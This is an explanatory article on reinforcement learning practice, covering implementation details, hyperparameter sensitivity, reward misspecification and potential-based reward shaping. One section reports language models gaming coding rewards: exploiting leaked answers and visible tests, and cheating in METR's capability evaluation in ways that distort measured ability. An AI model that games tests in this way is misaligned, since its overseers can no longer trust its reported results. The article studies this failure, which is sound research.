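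Clipping with a limit of 0.2 is also meant to stop any update from making an action more than 1.2 times as probable as before. On the Humanoid, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded this limit in all three versions of PPO, with or without clipping. The average KL divergence stayed within reasonable bounds, but it kept rising in PPO without the code-level steps, while in ordinary PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

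### How far practice was from theory

Two years earlier, largely the same group had tested whether PPO and TRPO behave as their theory predicts. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues first examined the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the weights. In practice, an agent estimates it from about 2,000 steps. They measured how closely this estimate matched one from ten million steps, which they treated as the true direction.

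The agreement was poor, and it got worse on harder tasks and as training continued. Sometimes the estimated direction was unrelated to the true one, or pointed slightly away from it. The agents still improved, and Ilyas and colleagues could not fully explain why.

The value network fitted its training targets well, but those targets came partly from its own earlier estimates. On Walker2d, its predictions differed from the true returns by about 50%. It was still useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

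Ilyas and colleagues also studied the objective that PPO and TRPO maximise in place of the return. Early in training, changes that raised this objective also raised the return. Later, with the usual amount of data, they often lowered it. With several hundred times more data, changes that raised TRPO's objective raised the return again, but those that raised PPO's still tended to lower it.

This helps to explain why undocumented steps could matter so much. If the theory described training accurately, a programmer could tell from the equations which details were safe to change. With estimates this rough, anything that changes the size or noise of an update can affect the result, including steps that aren't in the equations. Other researchers found in 2018 that fairly simple random search could match PPO and TRPO on many of the same tasks.

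Ilyas and colleagues mention a claim by Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that many of the sensitivity problems disappear when each update uses far more data. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents used about 500 times as many observations per update as the agents in these experiments. Someone who trains on a real robot can't collect data on that scale.

### A gain from a missing division

The undocumented details could also mislead an algorithm's inventors. Policy-gradient methods reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the return, from the actual return. The standard baseline depends only on the state. In 2017 and 2018, several groups let it depend on the action as well, and reported that this greatly reduced the noise without adding systematic error, or bias, to the gradient.

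Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the noise in the gradient into three parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_\tau + \Sigma_a + \Sigma_s$$

$\Sigma_s$ comes from visiting only some of the possible states, $\Sigma_a$ from trying only one action in each, and $\Sigma_\tau$ from seeing only one of the trajectories that could follow. A baseline that depends on the action can reduce only $\Sigma_a$. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a learned action-dependent baseline reduced the noise no more than a learned baseline that depended only on the state.

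That left the published improvements unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the programs that the inventors had released. Q-Prop, one of the new methods, was supposed to subtract the baseline $\phi(s,a)$ in one term and add back its average effect in another. The program actually computed

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\left(\hat A - \phi(s,a) - \hat\mu\right)\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_a[\phi(s,a)]$$

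where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of $\hat A - \phi(s,a)$ in the batch. The program divided the first term by $\hat\sigma$ but not the second, so the two no longer balanced and the gradient was biased.

Tucker and colleagues corrected this by dividing both terms, and ran each version with ten random seeds. The corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, while the original program beat both. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, all three did equally well. The original program's advantage came from the missing division, which added some bias but reduced noise.

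Another group had reported that an action-dependent baseline reduced the noise by up to a factor of a million. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a badly trained value network. An ordinary state-dependent baseline, added to the same program, reduced the noise about as much. The other group had also fitted its baseline to the same data it then used for the update, which introduces bias. The biased version did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

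Four of the five people who wrote the Q-Prop paper were among Tucker's co-authors. The team stressed that they could not have done the work without the released code. The same analysis led them to a real improvement. Episodes in these tasks have a fixed maximum length, but most value networks ignore how much time is left. Building the remaining time into the value estimate improved TRPO on every task they tested, without adding bias.

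### A quarter of a million agents

Varying one setting at a time takes little computation but can mislead, as the disagreements between the 2017 studies show. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents. With every choice set to match the Baselines version of PPO, the program performed about as well as the PPO paper reported.

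They started from a configuration that worked, sorted the 50 choices into eight groups of related ones, and randomised one group at a time together with the learning rate. Randomising all 50 at once would nearly always have included a bad choice, and one is enough to stop an agent from learning. They trained three agents per combination and kept the middle score. For each value of a setting, they looked at how well the best 5% of combinations using it did, which is roughly what a researcher would find by trying 20 combinations.

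The most surprising result was that agents learned much faster if their actions at the start of training were close to zero, varied little, and hardly depended on what they observed. Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised performance on the Humanoid by 66%. Publications rarely mentioned this setting.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found more in PPO's favor than Engstrom and colleagues did. They compared several ways of updating the policy, and PPO's did best on four of the five tasks and near the best on HalfCheetah, while the plain policy gradient did worse than PPO on all five. Both groups conclude that updates need a limit, but they differ on how much PPO's particular limit contributes.

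Some results still depended on the other settings. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and a close variant usually did best. Andrychowicz and colleagues found ReLU worst. On HalfCheetah, the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 units per layer, far fewer than the 400 and 300 units with which PPO had performed very badly in 2017, but value networks could be much larger without harm. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not explain why rescaling the value network's targets helped on some tasks and hurt on Walker2d.

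The study's recommendations are a good starting point for PPO on similar tasks. But they come from tests on five simulated bodies, and the median score of three agents is a poor measure of how often an agent fails. They also include tuning the discount factor for each task, so even the largest study of its kind did not produce one group of settings that works for every task.

### One configuration for many tasks

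If sensitivity to settings were only a sign of immature tools, better algorithms should need less tuning, and some do. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each handle varied benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes how unusual it is for one group of settings to work across different tasks. Rainbow was a standard choice for Atari, and TD3, a successor of DDPG, for MuJoCo. TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and TD3 updates its target network (the older network that supplies its training targets) about 40 times as often. Neither algorithm's settings could be expected to work on the other's tasks.

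Their own algorithm, MR.Q, uses one set of hyperparameters on 118 environments from four benchmarks, including both games and simulated robots. An encoder network first turns each state and action into a list of numbers, $z$. Training adjusts the encoder so that simple linear formulas can predict the reward $r$ and the next state from $z$:

$$L = \left(z^\top w - r\right)^2 + \lambda \left\lVert z^\top W - \bar z' \right\rVert^2$$

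Here $w$ and $W$ are learned weights, $\bar z'$ is an older encoder's description of the next state, and $\lambda$ balances the two errors. The implemented version also predicts whether the episode will end. The policy and value networks receive only the encoder's output, so they can be the same whether the agent observes images or joint angles. MR.Q also rescales rewards using their average in its replay memory, so no one has to choose a multiplier for each task.

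Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a simpler version, an accurate model of rewards and dynamics guarantees accurate values. The guarantee weakens as the discount factor approaches 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error in the values can be up to 100 times the error in the model. The working version drops the assumptions behind the proof because they made training unstable.

Fujimoto and colleagues still had to find MR.Q's single configuration, drawing on earlier work to assemble design choices that did well across well-known benchmarks. They tuned it once instead of once per task. MR.Q also needs a different encoder for images than for lists of numbers. Users whose tasks resemble the benchmarks benefit from this work, but it may not carry over to unusual tasks.

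General algorithms have other drawbacks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are complicated and slow to train, and Fujimoto and colleagues designed MR.Q partly to avoid these problems. PPO also runs on almost any task, but it needs much more experience and sometimes extensive retuning. Runs can still differ when the settings are fixed, and in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, TD-MPC2's runs varied almost as much as SAC's.

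### Defaults that still differ

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its settings than on its mathematics, and gives several examples from Atari. The inventors of SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game, reported that it beat Rainbow when both had only about two hours of play. Other researchers then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was much stronger. Switching DQN from the optimiser it had used since 2015 to Adam also improved it significantly. A 2024 study found that both the settings and the length of training can change which algorithm performs better.

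Choices about the environment also matter, and researchers often don't report them. Castro varied how many frames DQN repeated each action for and how many past frames it received as input, and performance changed greatly. The comparison between DQN and Rainbow could also change depending on which games he included. Security applications involve similar choices, such as how to represent the environment to the web-security agent that McFadden and colleagues tested in 2026.

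Some of these choices are hidden in the default settings of tested libraries. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and a program can treat the loss of one life as the end of an episode. DQN's training target then contains no future reward after that point, so the agent learns to treat losing a life like losing the game. Castro found that this option can have a large effect on the scores. It is on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 and off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium. Someone who trains DQN with CleanRL's defaults is therefore training it on a different task from someone who uses Dopamine's defaults on the same game, and running more seeds won't remove any difference this causes in their scores.

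## A boat race and a summariser: scores that missed the goal

A good codebase and well-chosen settings make an agent better at earning its reward, but they don't help if the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designer wants. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and a year later Salesforce, a business software company, trained one to summarise news articles. Both scored very well on rewards that didn't match what their designers wanted.

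### The boat that didn't finish

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

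The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought it raced better than people do.

The loop earned more than any boat can earn by completing the course in the normal way, so the reward was at fault and the search had succeeded. The 20% margin over human players doesn't show this by itself, because they may have missed many targets.

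DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. This can happen when a shaping reward is not "potential-based", meaning that it doesn't have the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a fixed measure of progress, such as the distance covered along the course, and the boat moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that circles back to where it started loses as much on the way back as it gained on the way out, so a lap earns nothing. Targets that reappear pay again on every lap.

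Irpan mentions a simpler reward, +1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise. Circling would earn nothing, but the reward is sparse, so an untrained agent might never finish a race and get the reward it needs to learn.

Clark and Amodei also proposed having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people rate its behaviour as it trained. The agent could also learn from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. They warned that an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the consequences were more serious.

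Irpan was annoyed when the post came out. He thought it was "blindingly obvious" that an agent does strange things when its reward is wrong. When he wrote his own essay, though, he found that the boat video was still the most compelling example of the problem, and he conceded that it had been a good post.

### Summaries made of fragments

The Salesforce example is less odd, because the researchers chose a standard measure of quality in their field. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a summary written by a person. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both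 texts in the same order.

The usual training method teaches the network to predict the next word of the human summary. Paulus and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't produce the best ROUGE scores. During training the network always gets the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own words, so its mistakes accumulate. There are also many good ways to summarise an article, but the network is trained to match only one.

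Reinforcement learning can train on the ROUGE score directly. The summariser is the agent, each word is an action, and the reward arrives when the summary is complete. For each article the network writes one summary, $y^s$, by sampling words from its probabilities and another, $\hat y$, by always taking the most probable word. With $r$ as the ROUGE-L score, training minimises

$$L_{RL} = \left(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\right)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t)$$

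This is a policy gradient whose advantage is the sampled summary's lead over the other one.

Paulus and colleagues first trained the network on word prediction, then continued either with reinforcement learning alone or with a mixture of the two. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had produced it. The first row of the table, included for comparison, comes from earlier research on the same collection of articles.

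| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 | not rated | not rated |
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-L score by 3.6 points but lowered the readability score by 2.6. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a Formula One report included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the word-prediction summary of the same report scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

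Whether the reward or the search was at fault is harder to tell here than with the boat. The fair comparison is between policies that work from the article alone, because the network can't see the reference when it summarises a new article. The human summary gets a perfect ROUGE score because it is the reference, so its score doesn't show that the search failed. The version trained on the reward alone scored 2.2 points higher on ROUGE-L than the mixed version, whose summaries were much more readable. It scored 3.6 points higher than the article's own first three sentences, which are presumably readable. Among these policies, the one with the worst writing got the highest reward, although a readable policy that nobody found might have scored higher still.

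The mixture combined the two objectives:

$$L_{mixed} = w\,L_{RL} + (1-w)\,L_{ML}$$

Here $L_{ML}$ is the word-prediction loss and $w$ is 0.9984. The weight also corrects for the different sizes of the two terms, so a value this close to 1 doesn't make the training almost pure reinforcement learning. $L_{RL}$ is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small. The word-prediction term penalises text that no person would write, so the network can't raise its score by adding fragments.

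On a second collection, from the New York Times, the mixture's ROUGE-L score was only 0.17 points below that of reinforcement learning alone. However, nobody rated the summaries for accuracy. The mixed version's summary of the Formula One report describes Jenson Button as a team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which isn't in the article. Irpan concluded that the Salesforce model worked if you "massaged the RL carefully enough".

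### Stronger agents and wrong rewards

If the reward is at fault, improving the agent should make the result worse. To test this, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately wrong proxy rewards and scored them on a second reward treated as the true goal. They built nine such pairs in four simulations, covering road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Within each simulation, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

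In one traffic task the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. The far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

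In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly, when the policy changed from one kind of behaviour to another. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

Whether one of the five counts as a failure depends on what the true goal is. The insulin agent was trained to reduce health risk, and larger networks did reduce it, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues took cost to be the true goal, as it might be for a patient with little money, but many patients would call the result a success.

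The other four cases show that a wrong reward can be harmless. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane and shoots at enemies, one proxy rewarded staying alive and firing as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more. A different Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, was also harmless as networks grew, but as training went on the true reward rose and then declined.

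Agents can exploit a proxy even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in all but one of the environments they tested, yet agents still exploited several of the proxies. The correlation describes the situations an agent currently encounters, and it may not hold in those the agent reaches with further training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector performed close to or worse than chance on at least one task.

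*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with proxy rewards. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this holds only when the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so in all other cases some change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. This doesn't mean that training will find that change, and safe proxies can exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from.

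Rewards learned from people can fail in the same way. Pan and colleagues recall that an agent in the 2017 human-preferences work learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong without trying to win the point. In a 2020 study of summarisation, optimising a learned reward too strongly produced summaries that people liked less. The same problem had occurred with ROUGE, although the learned reward was a better measure.

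Irpan wrote that present-day examples of misspecified rewards "happen all the time", but he thought agents far more often got stuck in poor behaviour that earned less than the intended behaviour. Pan's results suggest that exploitation was the less common failure in 2018 because an agent that can barely learn a task seldom gets far enough to find a loophole. If so, exploitation should become a larger share of failures as agents improve.

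### Language models and their tests

When companies train language models on programming tasks, passing tests is a better reward than word overlap. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and recommend using tests as the main reward whenever the program can be run. They recommend similarity to a reference answer only as a supplement, or for tasks where no code can be run. Researchers who train models to describe code in plain language still reward word overlap, and one group combined it with word prediction, much as Paulus and colleagues had.

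However, tests cover only some cases, and the model often works in the same computer environment as the material used to grade it. In one early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), the model exploited leaked answers in 12.33% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84% of the ones that earned a reward, so training was reinforcing the exploitation. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified.

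Exploitation learned on one kind of task can also carry over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports tests on programming problems that were not part of the training. One model's rate of exploiting the visible tests rose from 4% before this training to 41% after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Another model's rate rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

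*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from leading companies on tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. The models exploited the shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which began from the same pretrained network as R1-Zero but had mainly supervised training afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. Each model attempted about 180 tasks, counting every step of the longer chains, so these rates would correspond to about one exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. That gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two models differed in all their later training.

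Thaman also restricted what the models could reach and change while they worked. This cut exploitation by 88%, from about 6.5% of tasks to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. So much of the fault lay in the test environments, which people can fix. But some models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to find.

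The relation between ability and exploitation is less simple than Pan's experiments suggest. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but none closed it. Letting an agent keep revising its program didn't reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

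Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A program can pass tests of single features and fail when they are combined because the model is bad at software engineering, and weaker models would do worse for that reason alone. The gap is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but it measures exploitation only roughly.

Exploitation also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same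 agent software. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measure. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks where it cheated honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

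METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

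## Stacking blocks: a reward function built by hand

The boat game's points and the ROUGE score existed before anyone trained an agent on them. Most robot tasks come with no score, so someone has to write the reward function. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) for a simulated arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They published the reward term by term and described several ways earlier versions went wrong.

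### The task and its reward

The arm has six joints and three fingers, and the agent sets the speed of all nine at every step. It observes the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the pinch point, where the fingertips would meet. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

The simplest reward is 1 on every step when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues first tried rewards of this kind separately on each half of the task, lifting a brick off the table and stacking a brick that started in the gripper. Ordinary DDPG, which updates its networks once per step, made no progress on stacking in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps for stacking and 300,000 for lifting.

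The sparse reward failed on the full task because an agent that moves at random is very unlikely to grasp a brick and then stack it. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate stages.

| Term | What it measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Distance from the pinch point to brick 1 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reach | Pinch point is inside a box around brick 1 | 0.125 |
| Grasp | Brick 1 is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
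| Carry | Distance from the grasped brick 1 to its place on brick 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack | Brick 1 is on brick 2 | 1 |

The ranges fit together like a staircase, in which the agent earns the reward for the highest stage it has reached:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,g & \text{if brick 1 is lifted} \\ 0.125 & \text{if the pinch point is at brick 1} \\ 0.125\,f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

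Here $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the fingers approach brick 1, and $g$ does the same as brick 1 approaches its place on brick 2.

Ten agents were trained with each of four versions of the reward. In a second experiment, some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks start on the table | Brick sometimes starts in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No learning | No learning |
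| Grasp and stack | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents solve the full task |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learns to grasp much sooner but never stacks | Better than without the extra starts |
| All five terms | Solves the full task | Faster and more reliable |

The third reward failed because an agent holding the brick received 0.25 per step wherever the brick was. The carry term corrects this by increasing the reward as the brick gets closer to its target position. With all five terms, the agents learned the task in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours. From 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

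Shaping helps some algorithms more than others. The 2017 paper *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* compared DDPG with NPG, a policy-gradient method, on robot-hand tasks. It found sparse rewards mostly ineffective. With shaped rewards, NPG began to learn, though some of its movements looked unnatural, and DDPG still struggled.

In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a real Sawyer arm learned in under two hours to stack a Lego block it was already holding, which is the easier half of the stacking task.

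### How earlier versions failed

Popov and colleagues report three failures caused by their reward design. In one, the agent learned from the reach and grasp terms to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

In another case, the agent wouldn't stack, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The 3 cm threshold probably explains this. A Duplo brick is about 2 cm tall, so a brick being lowered onto another drops below 3 cm before it arrives. If the last part of the descent takes ten steps without reward, the agent loses 2.5 points of grasping reward. Once the bricks are stacked, it gets 0.75 more per step than it did for grasping, so it makes up the loss in four steps. But it has to complete the whole descent while exploring to discover this, since a partial descent only loses reward.

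In the third failure, the agent flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. Irpan writes, more specifically, that the program measured lifting by the height of the brick's bottom face. If a brick 6 cm long is flipped onto its end, the face that was on the bottom is vertical and its centre is 3 cm above the table, so the agent can collect a reward for lifting without lifting the brick off the table.

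Whether this counts as reward exploitation depends on the task. If the agent only had to lift the brick, tipping it would earn the same reward and be easier, so the reward would be at fault. On the full task, suppose the faulty term gave 0.25 per step for a tipped brick. An agent that tipped the brick after 30 steps and held it there would earn 30 points from this term, while one that stacked the bricks after 50 steps would earn 100 from the stacking term. Stacking would still earn more, so an agent that kept tipping bricks would be stuck in a local optimum that the faulty term had created.

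Irpan also repeats a story from a researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand meant to hammer in a nail. The first reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the hand punched it in without the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand then picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another story, a colleague's agent had to navigate a room, and the episode ended without a penalty if it left. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to find, so the agent learned to leave. Irpan says these accounts are second-hand and he has seen no videos, but he finds them plausible.

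The first reward for the hammering task measured the result correctly, and the nail did go in. But the reward left out how the hand drove the nail, which the designers also cared about. Each term added to fix a gap like this gives the agent another way to earn reward without doing the task.

### Rarely found or easily exploited

In the stacking task, agents never found the sparse reward, and a shaped reward could reinforce the wrong behaviour. Irpan described two ways to stop agents from tipping the brick. The designer could reward only a finished stack, which sometimes works, or keep adding reward terms and adjusting their sizes until the right behaviour appeared. He called the second "a very unfulfilling fight" and said he had never felt he learned anything from it.

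Popov and colleagues found another way by changing where the episodes start. They let a previously trained controller perform the task for a random number of steps, then handed the arm to the learning agent. Sometimes the brick was already almost in place, so the agent could by chance earn the sparse reward, which was given only for a finished stack. It later learned to earn the reward from further away. All ten agents learned the full task within a million steps, a tenth of the limit for the shaped reward.

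The million steps don't include training the first controller, so the saving is smaller than it looks. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could replace that controller, but someone or something must already be able to do the task.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Designers faced the same dilemma long before deep learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

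Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a bicycle moving along four positions in a row, with a goal at the end. Each move between positions loses 1 and the last step to the goal earns 100, so riding straight there earns 97. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

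Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this. Their answer was potential-based shaping, the rule that CoastRunners' targets broke. With a potential $\Phi$ as the measure of progress, the shaped reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. The loop's total reward is −2, the same as before shaping.

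This works for any route because the shaping rewards cancel. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

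The proof by Ng and colleagues reaches the same conclusion through the values of actions. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of an action under the original reward, its value under the shaped reward is

$$Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted number depends on the state and not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. Klassen adds that the same relation holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

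The table shows both kinds of shaping for the tipped brick. Suppose the faulty height measure registers a lift, the agent holds the brick in that position for 120 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bonus adds 0.25 to the reward on each of those steps. The potential is 0.25 while the brick counts as lifted and 0 otherwise.

| What happens | Number of steps | Bonus per step | Potential-based reward per step |
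|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tips the brick | 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475 |
| It holds the brick there | 119 | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025 |
| It lets go | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Discounted total | | 17.5 | 0 |

The bonus rewards the agent at every step it holds a tipped brick. With the potential, the agent gets a small reward for tipping the brick, a small penalty for each step it waits, and a penalty when it lets go that cancels the rest of the reward. Lifting the brick properly also gives no net reward, so the agent gains only by stacking.

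The cancellation can be incomplete when episodes have a fixed length. In Popov's task, $\gamma^T$ would be $0.99^{150}$, or about 0.22, so an agent still holding the tipped brick at the end would keep about 22% of that state's potential. The designer can remove this remainder by setting the potential of the final state to zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes which policy is best under the shaped reward, but not how quickly an agent will find it, or whether it will. The agent still receives a reward of 0.2475 when it tips the brick, so a faulty height measure can still steer it towards the wrong behaviour early in training. If the original reward $r$ already favours the wrong behaviour, potential-based shaping will not correct that.

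How much a potential helps depends on how well it predicts future rewards. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would give every state a shaped value of zero and make learning easy. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step costs 1, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the cost of reaching the goal, estimated as the distance divided by 0.8.

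Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that uses the potential as its initial value estimates. This explains why the method is safe but limited, since the potential serves only as a first guess, which speeds up learning if it is good and has to be unlearned if it is bad.

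*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. But its results depended much less on the size of each reward term, which made the reward easier to tune. Someone who spends weeks adjusting coefficients might value this more than the theorem.

### How people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, of whom 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then used a small task called Hungry-Thirsty to study how trial and error affects the resulting reward functions.

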